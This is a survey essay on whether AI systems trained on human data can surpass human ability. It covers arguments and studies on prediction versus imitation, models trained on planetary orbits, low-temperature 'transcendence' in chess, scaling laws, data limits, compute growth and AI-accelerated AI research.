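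The philosophical argument behind the hypothesis, which Lerchner (2026) makes in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, is that AI can simulate consciousness but cannot have it. He says a person forms the concept of red by experiencing many red things and extracting what they share. An algorithm can group red images without human labels, but Lerchner says the group is only a dense region in a mathematical space, because the algorithm has never experienced red. Even if he is right about experience, the algorithm's grouping could be just as useful for making predictions. Lerchner himself says that AI simulates the recombination of concepts flawlessly. His argument would need a further step to show that a lack of experience limits what AI can discover.

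Genewein and colleagues also suggest that large groups of AI systems might go far beyond human level even if each one stops near it. Millions of copies could divide up a problem, specialise and exchange results quickly. Human science offers some support for this, since it took many people to get from medieval physics to quantum mechanics. But some of those people formed new concepts, and a million copies of a system that cannot do so may only recombine the old ones faster. A collective could still outperform any human organisation at many tasks that need no new concepts. Genewein and colleagues say AI may need to shift towards learning by interaction to get past the barrier to forming new concepts, which is close to what Silver and Sutton recommend.

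### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models should be compared to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, not to minds. All of these let people use information that other people have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about its supply, and someone can act on it without knowing any of them. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on the work of millions of earlier letter writers and of the workers who rated the model's answers.

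In their account, the new information comes from people, who observe a changing world, revise their ideas about it and invent new goals. Technology then spreads the results. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They accept that a model might reveal patterns that no individual could see, because it brings together so many texts. They also accept that an artificial system could in principle discover truths as people do. But they judged in 2025 that existing attempts were very far from doing so, and that making large models larger would not achieve it.

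Two of them, Farrell and Shalizi, add a statistical argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Training for good average performance favours common cases over rare ones. If a disease appears in one medical record out of 10,000, a model that always misses it loses only 0.01% of its accuracy. Anything "genuinely novel" is rarer still, and the model may give no sign that it cannot handle the case.

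This describes a base model well but current agents less well, because agents also learn from results that weren't in their human data, such as failed tests. Farrell and Shalizi call later training post-processing, which understates its role in current models. Their statistical argument still applies to subjects where results can't be checked this way and the model has little besides human text to learn from.

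### Traders who see only prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models people and AI systems trading a single risky asset to calculate who keeps the advantage. Each human trader has some inexact private information about what the asset is worth, such as an impression from visiting a factory. The AI traders have no private information, but they see the price and learn by trial and error which trades make money. A third group buys and sells at random, which makes the price a less reliable guide to the asset's value.

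Under the model's assumptions, the AI traders all learn the strategy that a perfectly rational trader would use if the price were the only information available. The most sophisticated human traders still always earn more, because they can draw the same conclusions from the price and also have private information. They also trade less aggressively, because they expect the AI traders to detect their trades in the price. Because the AI traders all follow the same strategy, they move the price against themselves, and as their number grows without limit, each one's profit falls to zero.

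Less sophisticated humans, who use their private information correctly but ignore the information in the price, can lose to the AI traders, but only when random trading is low and private information is of middling quality. These humans don't need the price if private information is very good, and the price contains too little for the AI traders to learn from if it is very poor.

The result qualifies Silver and Sutton's argument, because the AI traders learn from profit, which is about as grounded as a reward can be. Trial and error did not take them past the best humans because everything they observed about the asset had already passed through other traders' decisions. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions that the most sophisticated humans reason without limit, which no real trader can do, and that the AI traders have no sources of their own. If a real trading firm gave its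 AI system satellite images of factory car parks, or had it read thousands of company filings overnight, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the best humans outperform it.

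## The view that a model can surpass the people it learns from

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. Researchers who doubt that human data limits a model's ability often start from this point. Others have worked out when a model that only imitates people can outperform them by cancelling out their mistakes or combining what they know.

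### Why prediction can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a text can be much harder to predict than it was to write. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only has to pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. If it cannot, and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its log loss on the first factor is 3.04. A model that can factor the number has a loss of zero, provided the page always puts the smaller prime first. Training therefore favours an ability that the author never needed. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor very large numbers this way.

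Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the sections before it. A journalist reports an event that nobody foresaw. A lyricist may spend an hour on a verse, while the model gets a fixed amount of computation for each token. Websites also hold records of games between chess programs far stronger than any person, and predicting those moves reliably would take superhuman skill at chess.

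A model can predict a writer's mistakes better if it knows things the writer didn't. If it could tell from the rest of the page which writers were about to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, its log loss would fall from 0.61 to almost zero, but it would need to understand those writers well. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can imitate a person's mistakes without being as error-prone herself. But the model would still write "Sydney" whenever it expected the writer to, so someone who only had it continue the text would not benefit from its better knowledge.

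*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to science. Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer of the late 1500s, carefully recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind their motion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has read nothing written after 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it seems to reverse direction for a couple of months as the Earth overtakes it. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the AI helped to predict the date of the reversal. It would not matter that Brahe couldn't predict that date himself, because he recorded where Mars actually appeared.

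This is a direct answer to Silver and Sutton's claim that existing data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. After Brahe's death, Johannes Kepler used the evidence in Brahe's journals to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse, even though the journals did not contain the laws of planetary motion.

The answer is weaker where people write down opinions instead of observations. A model trained in 1980 to predict doctors' laboratory reports on stomach tissue might have learned to connect ulcers with bacteria. When a patient asked for the cause, it could still have blamed stress, because a doctor would have written that.

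Training also does not always produce the abilities it rewards. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that it describes the training task, whereas its title makes a claim about the resulting models. One noted that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach. Another objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the task is harder than being human, since the things people try to do, such as achieving their goals, are not limited to human level either. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training on human text is enough "in principle", and they acknowledge in a footnote studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

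### What models trained on orbits learned

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the Brahe example. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. On solar systems it had never seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

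Next they tested whether the model would use Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They gave the model the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did poorly.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They included two known forces from every system in the test, which fixes the effect of the masses and leaves only the distance to vary. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. The same program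 found Newton's law all five times when applied to a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb that worked for particular subsets of the data.

They also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the estimates were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now about a year and a half old.

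A second experiment suggests why a model can predict well without learning the underlying theory. Vafa and colleagues trained models on moves from the board game Othello until nearly all of their predicted moves were legal. When they trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training had rewarded legal moves, and the model had kept track of only as much of the board as it needed to produce them.

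The orbit data had a similar gap, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. It calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse. An ellipse therefore predicted everything in the data, and a model that worked out forces could have done no better. Real planets disturb one another slightly, so a model that used forces would have some advantage given a long enough series of precise observations.

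*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the model also represented space inaccurately. Coordinates were divided into 7,000 separate tokens, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones, and the model had to learn which were close together. Even after training, the best linear readout of its tokens accounted for only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A model that cannot measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

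Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to the past positions so that the models would learn to correct small errors. They then checked which physical quantities a linear formula could recover from the networks' internal activity. In models that saw the previous 100 positions, the formula recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, scoring about 0.998 out of 1, and the force less well, at about 0.9. In models that saw only the last two positions, it scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

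The arithmetic of a short time step helps to explain the reversal. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, G is the gravitational constant, M is the star's mass and Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx \mathbf{r}_t + (\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1}) - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}$$

The planet repeats its last step, and gravity bends the path by the amount in the final term. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM equal to 1 and a time step of 0.2, the bend is 0.04, a fifth of the step's length. Liu and colleagues used the same value of GM throughout, so a model given two positions had little left to learn except how gravity depends on position. This makes it less surprising that they found the force inside the model.

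The models given more positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. In this setting, training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's by restricting the model's input to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew the form of his equations.

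In a separate article, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that many different internal models can do equally well at a single task. For example, people can predict where a ball will land without knowing any equations. He recommends training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where fitting an ellipse fails but Newton's laws still work. Pretraining text is far more varied than a set of orbits, which gives some reason to expect models to learn more general theories from it, but these experiments did not test that.

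*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the token-based method but also trained the model to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts of positions over 128 steps, even though the model did not use the reported values when forecasting. A network of the same design could therefore forecast better than prediction training alone had taught it to, although that training scores one step at a time and small errors can build up over 128. Greater accuracy on a physical quantity did not always improve forecasts. The extra knowledge also came from people, who calculated the angular momentum for the model to learn.

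So the orbit studies support part of the Brahe argument. Training on positions alone took a model well past what Brahe understood, to something very like Kepler's ellipses, but not to the theory that explains them, partly because the data did not reward going further. The difference between predicting and explaining matters for researchers who use predictive models to estimate the properties of compounds not yet made. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

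### The mathematics of transcendence

Zhang and colleagues study a simpler way to surpass people, which needs no new theory of the world. Suppose a model learns from k experts, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question in the training data. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest log loss is the exact average of the experts:

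$$\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Write R(f) for the average test score of someone, or something, that answers according to f. The model transcends its experts if

$$R(\text{model}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

At temperature 1 this cannot happen. Sampling from the averaged probabilities is the same as picking an expert at random for each question and giving that expert's answer, so

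$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

At other temperatures τ, the usual rule is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling.

In a simple example, three experts answer questions with four possible answers. Each knows a different third of the subject perfectly and guesses on the rest. An expert gets full marks on one third of the questions and a quarter of the marks on the other two thirds, which comes to 50%. On any question, one expert gives the right answer with certainty and the other two give it with probability 1/4, so the average probability of the right answer is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or 1/2. Each of the three wrong answers has an average probability of 1/6.

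At temperature 1, the model is right half the time, the same as each expert. At 0.5, the right answer's probability before rescaling is 1/4 and the wrong answers' are 1/36 each, or 1/12 in total, so the model is right 75% of the time. Near 0, the model always picks the most probable answer and is right every time.

Now suppose all three experts share a misconception and, on every question, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse, until it is always wrong.

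| Temperature | Each expert knows a different third | All experts share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature works like a majority vote because, if each expert has one vote and can split it among answers, an answer's averaged probability is its share of the votes. With the three specialists, the one who knows gives a full vote to the right answer and the two who guess spread theirs evenly, so the right answer gets one and a half votes and each wrong answer gets half a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model transcends its experts at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the winner of this vote scores higher on average than the best expert.

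A model can surpass its source even when it learns from only one expert. Suppose an expert knows every answer but picks at random 40% of the time. On four-option questions, the expert will be right 70% of the time, since a quarter of the random picks will be correct. A model trained only on this expert's answers would be right every time when sampled near temperature 0. This requires the expert's mistakes to be spread across different wrong answers.

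### Chess players and their mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained their chess models on records of human games from the website Lichess. They gave the models only the text of the moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

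At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. By the usual rating formulas, a player at that level should take more than 90% of the points against someone rated 1000. The advantage disappeared at temperature 1, as the proof predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. A weak player may make sensible moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of those blunders.

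A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player with mistakes added. Stronger players may share the same gaps in understanding, which a vote cannot correct.

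To test their explanation, the researchers measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in their sample. The variety fell as the rating limit rose, as the explanation requires. But most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measurement left out a large part of play. Another possibility is that a fairly small model, which has to track the board from text alone, reaches its own limit at a rating of around 1500 whoever it learns from.

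The researchers also tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This result supports the idea that sampling at low temperature removes errors in language as well as in chess, though the researchers did not compare the models with the best of the people who wrote their training text.

Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the result as a sign of superintelligence. They write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise new solutions that a human expert could not. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* similarly describes the study as a welcome step towards using AI to channel collective intelligence. The low-temperature model plays moves that the human players it learned from already favoured, but more consistently than any one of them.

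### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu and colleagues call this removal of errors "skill denoising". They describe two other ways a model can surpass the people it learns from. In skill selection, the model relies on whichever contributor knows the subject, and in skill generalization, it combines what several contributors know.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three with a network of facts such as "The capital of X is Y". They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and gave everything in it an invented name so that a model could not have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts, each with their own mixture of true and false beliefs, then wrote short paragraphs about the entries. The researchers trained language models on those paragraphs and tested them on the true facts.

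In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at low temperature, but close to 20% at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. The model clearly outperformed the best contributor at the task, although some experts already knew the answer to each question.

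Mistakes are often not independent, because people who know little about a subject tend to share the same misconception. In the example of the three specialists, suppose the two who don't know a topic always give the same wrong answer. Each specialist then scores 33%. If all three write equally often about every topic, two thirds of the answers on each topic are wrong, and a low-temperature model is always wrong. If each specialist instead writes 60% of the text on their own topic, the right answer is the most common one. The model then scores 60% at temperature 1, well above any specialist's 33%, and 100% near temperature 0. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question.

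With two experts, a and b, selection at temperature 1 requires that the better one on a question also tends to be the more likely author. Abreu and colleagues write this condition as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where r is an expert's expected score on question x, g is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it, and the average is over the test questions.

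The selection experiment grouped facts into 5,000 clusters, and each expert had their own areas of knowledge, covering only 1% or 10% of the whole. In one setting, the probability that experts mentioned a fact equaled their accuracy in that area, so they never wrote about areas where they knew nothing. In another, they mentioned facts from those areas a fifth of the time. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy, and they did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects.

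Selection mainly supports the view that a model can exceed people in the weakest sense, by being broader than any one of them. A model that scores almost 100% on the whole network far outperforms an expert who knows 1% of it, but it doesn't outperform that expert on the cluster they know perfectly.

Skill generalization proved much harder. Suppose one expert knows that a fictional singer was born in Orvania, and another knows that Orvania's capital is Tesk. Neither expert alone can name the capital of the singer's native country. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but when a question required facts from two different experts, it was right only 34% of the time. Guessing a common answer of the right type, such as a frequently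 mentioned city, would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%.

The score rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, in this case "Orvania", before giving its answer. Some expert could then answer each step, so the task becomes one of selection. Current models routinely write out their reasoning before they answer, so this figure is more relevant to them than the 34%. Even with the step written out, the model failed on more than a third of the questions it had the facts to answer.

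No single contributor could have given these answers, but they fall short of a discovery. The same is true of the treatment that combines two doctors' facts about a drug and a tumour.

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery. Their tests could not have detected it, because every correct answer came from a network of facts they had prepared. The orbit models come closer to skill discovery, because Liu and colleagues found the dimensions of an ellipse inside the networks although nobody had supplied them. But the researchers knew to look for those dimensions because Kepler had published his account of Mars's elliptical orbit in 1609.

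## The view that more computation leads past human level

Another argument that AI can exceed people is that developers can keep adding computation, ability tends to rise with it, and nothing obvious would stop the rise at human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel. Developers could train larger models on more data, invent new kinds of algorithm, organise many AI agents into groups that outperform any single one, or use AI to speed up AI research. New algorithms are the hardest of these to forecast, because past trends give little idea of when a breakthrough will come. The case for the other three starts with an unusually regular pattern in how models learn.

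### How error falls with scale

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a short formula to the log loss at the end of training:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training text. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

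DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the size term 0.05 and the data term 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing budget to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term rises to 0.08 but its data term falls to 0.16, so the formula gives it a lower loss. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found mistakes in how Hoffmann's team had fitted and rounded the formula's five values, so these figures are approximate. Their corrected fit still supports the main finding, that developers should increase parameters and text in roughly equal proportion. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to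 right.

Returns diminish steeply. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

The floor E measures how unpredictable text is, not how capable humans are. In the example where 30% of people name Sydney as the capital of Australia, no predictor can get its average loss below 0.61, even if it knows the correct answer. A loss of 1.69 means that a predictor typically gives the next token a probability of about 18%, since most sentences could continue in several ways. People's loss is far above this floor. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on web text and found people consistently worse than even GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. Models therefore passed the human level at predicting text years before they could do most office work.

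A lower loss also does not indicate which abilities a model has gained, because the loss is an average over every token. If one token in a million required factoring a product of two primes, as on Yudkowsky's imaginary web page, learning to do this would lower the average by about 0.000003. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.06 below Gopher's. On a large multi-subject exam, Chinchilla scored 14 percentage points higher than Gopher in anatomy and 5 points lower in college mathematics.

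*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with the same loss on the same training data end up with the same abilities. But researchers find it hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed attempts to predict performance on particular tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, and found that a simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. The formula gives good reason to expect larger models to predict text better, but it can't be used to calculate how large a model must be to outperform the best chemists.

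### Running out of human text

Under the formula, a larger model needs more text to make full use of its size, which is why developers worry about data. Model sizes are growing faster than the supply of useful new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images and video may last longer. Limited data is already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis of how fast AI could improve itself.

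Models can write any amount of new text, but Genewein and colleagues point to evidence from Shumailov and colleagues (2024) that a model trained repeatedly on its own output stops improving and can deteriorate. One reason is that rare material disappears. If a fact appears in 1% of documents and a model writes 100 new ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents cannot recover the fact, and more facts disappear with each generation. Sampling at a low temperature makes this worse. At a temperature of 0.5, a correct answer that only 30% of people give makes up about 16% of the model's answers and 3% of its successor's.

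Keeping human text in the mixture guards against this, because each generation of models trains on the original documents again. Forethought notes that such mixtures often work better than purely synthetic data. Genewein and colleagues list several groups, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), that have successfully trained models on generated data after selecting or supplementing it in some way.

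Checking a model's output can make the next model better, as well as prevent decline. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of eight and a proof checker discards the failures, its successor trains only on correct proofs, which are better than the model's usual work. AlphaZero improved at Go by a related method. Its neural network suggested moves, a search explored where they led and found better ones, and the network trained on the results. Each round gave the next search a better starting point. Such methods depend on a reliable check, or on extra computation that improves the answer. Go has both, but a historian's interpretation of a treaty can't be checked the way a win at Go can.

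### Many copies of one worker

Developers can also use more computation to run more copies of a model, even if no single copy becomes more capable. A hospital that needs another radiologist has to find someone who has spent over a decade in training. A developer can copy a trained model together with everything in its memory, move it to a faster computer, or run a thousand copies for one afternoon and then pause them. The copies can also pool what they learn. Each can calculate from its own experience how its parameters should change, and the developer can average those changes and apply the result to every copy. Human colleagues have to share experience through speech and writing, which is slow and loses much of it.

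Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. The number that developers can afford depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently algorithms use it. In the past decade, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5 times. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three gives

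$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For each copy of a model that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people alive.

They do not predict that the trend will last, and later models may each need much more computation, so fewer copies could run. Their more cautious figure assumes no growth in spending. Even then, the cost of running today's AI would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that now takes $1 billion in computation would cost just under $1,000 after ten years.

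*Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, contains the two newest estimates of parts of this growth, from October and November 2026. The table compares them with DeepMind's.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Effective compute, including better algorithms (Genewein and colleagues) | about 10× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | about 2.5× |
| Peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date (Epoch AI) | 2.6× |
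| Capacity of all those chips to run agents (Epoch AI) | 4.6× |

Chip sales and the total stock of chips can grow at different rates. If a new manufacturer's sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the stock of its chips grows 3.5-fold in the second year and 2.8-fold in the third. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold. Sales growth has also slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Epoch AI recorded a surge led by Nvidia's H100 chip.

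Epoch's figures don't include better algorithms, so they should be compared with only DeepMind's two hardware factors, which multiply to 3.75. If Epoch's 2.6 replaced those two factors and the algorithmic factor stayed at three, effective compute would grow 7.8 times a year and about 830 million times in a decade, a twelfth of DeepMind's total. The algorithmic factor is less certain than either hardware figure. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates from three to six, and a factor of six would raise the yearly growth to 15.6 times.

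The 4.6 in the last row comes from an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when each agent has about 262,000 tokens of earlier work in memory. That number depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how fast it moves data, both of which improved more than arithmetic speed in Nvidia's latest chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, gives a likely range of 4.2 to 5.1. It adds that Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput in a test with a real model. Epoch expects growth to slow. By its calculations, a GB300 can do eight times the agent work of the older H200, but the next generation will do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300.

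Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more computation does not translate directly into more intelligence. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need 35 times the computation to look one move further ahead. With ten billion times the computation, it could look only six or seven moves further. Chess programs became strong largely by learning which moves to ignore. Running more copies of a model also has limits. Human teams benefit partly from their members knowing different things, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much near-identical models can gain from working together. Such models could at least try thousands of different approaches to a problem at once, which is useful in research.

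### AI that speeds up AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion required a machine that could design a better machine. Genewein and colleagues describe several ways AI could help improve itself. It could write better training code, design better chips, or produce proofs, software tools and solved problems for the next model to learn from. Groups of agents could also specialise and use the resources this saves to support more agents. Some of this has begun. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Their research may have sped up by much less than their use of agents has grown.

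Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays fixed. Each time they double the efficiency of the software, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is usually harder to find. If it takes k times as much work as the last one, then the time it takes is

$$t_{\text{next}} = \frac{k}{2}\; t_{\text{last}}$$

Progress accelerates if k is below 2 and slows if k is above 2. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

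| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the top row, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Nothing physical can grow like that, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically flatten such a curve into an S shape long before then. Nobody knows at what level AI research would flatten out. Forecasters often express the same condition as r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. It is about 1.7 in the top row and about 0.6 in the bottom row.

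Research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Chip density doubled about 20 times over some 40 years, so each doubling took only about 16% more work than the last. If AI software were similar, k would be 1.16, far below the threshold. Genewein and colleagues add that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money in little more than a year.

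Experiments are a more serious obstacle, since extra researchers help little if they are all waiting for the same computers. Forethought adds that some new algorithms show their full benefit only in larger training runs. If progress would be half as fast without growth in training computation, r would halve. In the top row, it would fall from 1.7 to 0.85, and each doubling would then take longer than the last. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computation, not data.

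Forethought is more optimistic about data, because better software can reach the same ability with less computation and less data, so the process does not need an ever-growing supply of text. It does expect two other data problems. The first is that today's models are good at working with the transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such body of writing will exist, and the system may be worse at working with its own invention than with the transformer. The second problem is data quality. AI companies now pay experts for demonstrations, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once a system outperforms the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting itself harder problems.

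Forethought argues that both problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each doubling took 50% longer, the top row would begin 18, 13.5, 10.1, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. However, it bases the assumption of a constant slowdown on reasoning, not measurement. In this example, acceleration would stop if the slowdown factor, initially 1.5, grew by a third with each step. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay when AI can take over AI research.

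The difficulty of scoring AI's work could be one source of a growing handicap. To keep improving, a system needs quick and accurate scores on a wide range of tasks, including those it does better than any person. Genewein and colleagues regard providing such scores as an unsolved problem, and think self-improvement might stall or go wrong without them. Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. This is true of a mathematical proof, but less true of a ten-year research plan, whose results arrive too late to train the next model. AI could help by breaking such work into parts that people can check, but sound parts can still add up to a poor plan. A flawed score would also affect later models, because each generation would learn from the work the score had favoured.

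## The view that superintelligence is a system of people and machines

Some researchers expect superintelligence, if it comes, to be a system of people, AI systems and the institutions that connect them. For example, a laboratory where researchers direct thousands of AI agents can do work that neither the researchers nor the agents could do alone. Proponents of this view argue that human intelligence was always collective, so comparing a machine with one person is misleading. They predict that people who use AI can keep pace with AI that works alone, and they recommend that developers build AI to do research with people. Each of these positions could be right even if the other two were wrong.

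### Intelligence that no individual has

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that superintelligence will be a single enormous mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They say it is unclear what "human scale" means, because people's abilities depend on language, institutions and knowledge that no individual has in full. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy, and say the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

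Evans and colleagues also argue from history that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds and did not require better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing and law let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. Large language models learn from the record of all this, so they see these models as the next step in the same sequence. They expect the next jump to come from mixed groups of people and AI, which they call centaurs. In these groups, one person might direct many agents, or one AI system might serve many people.

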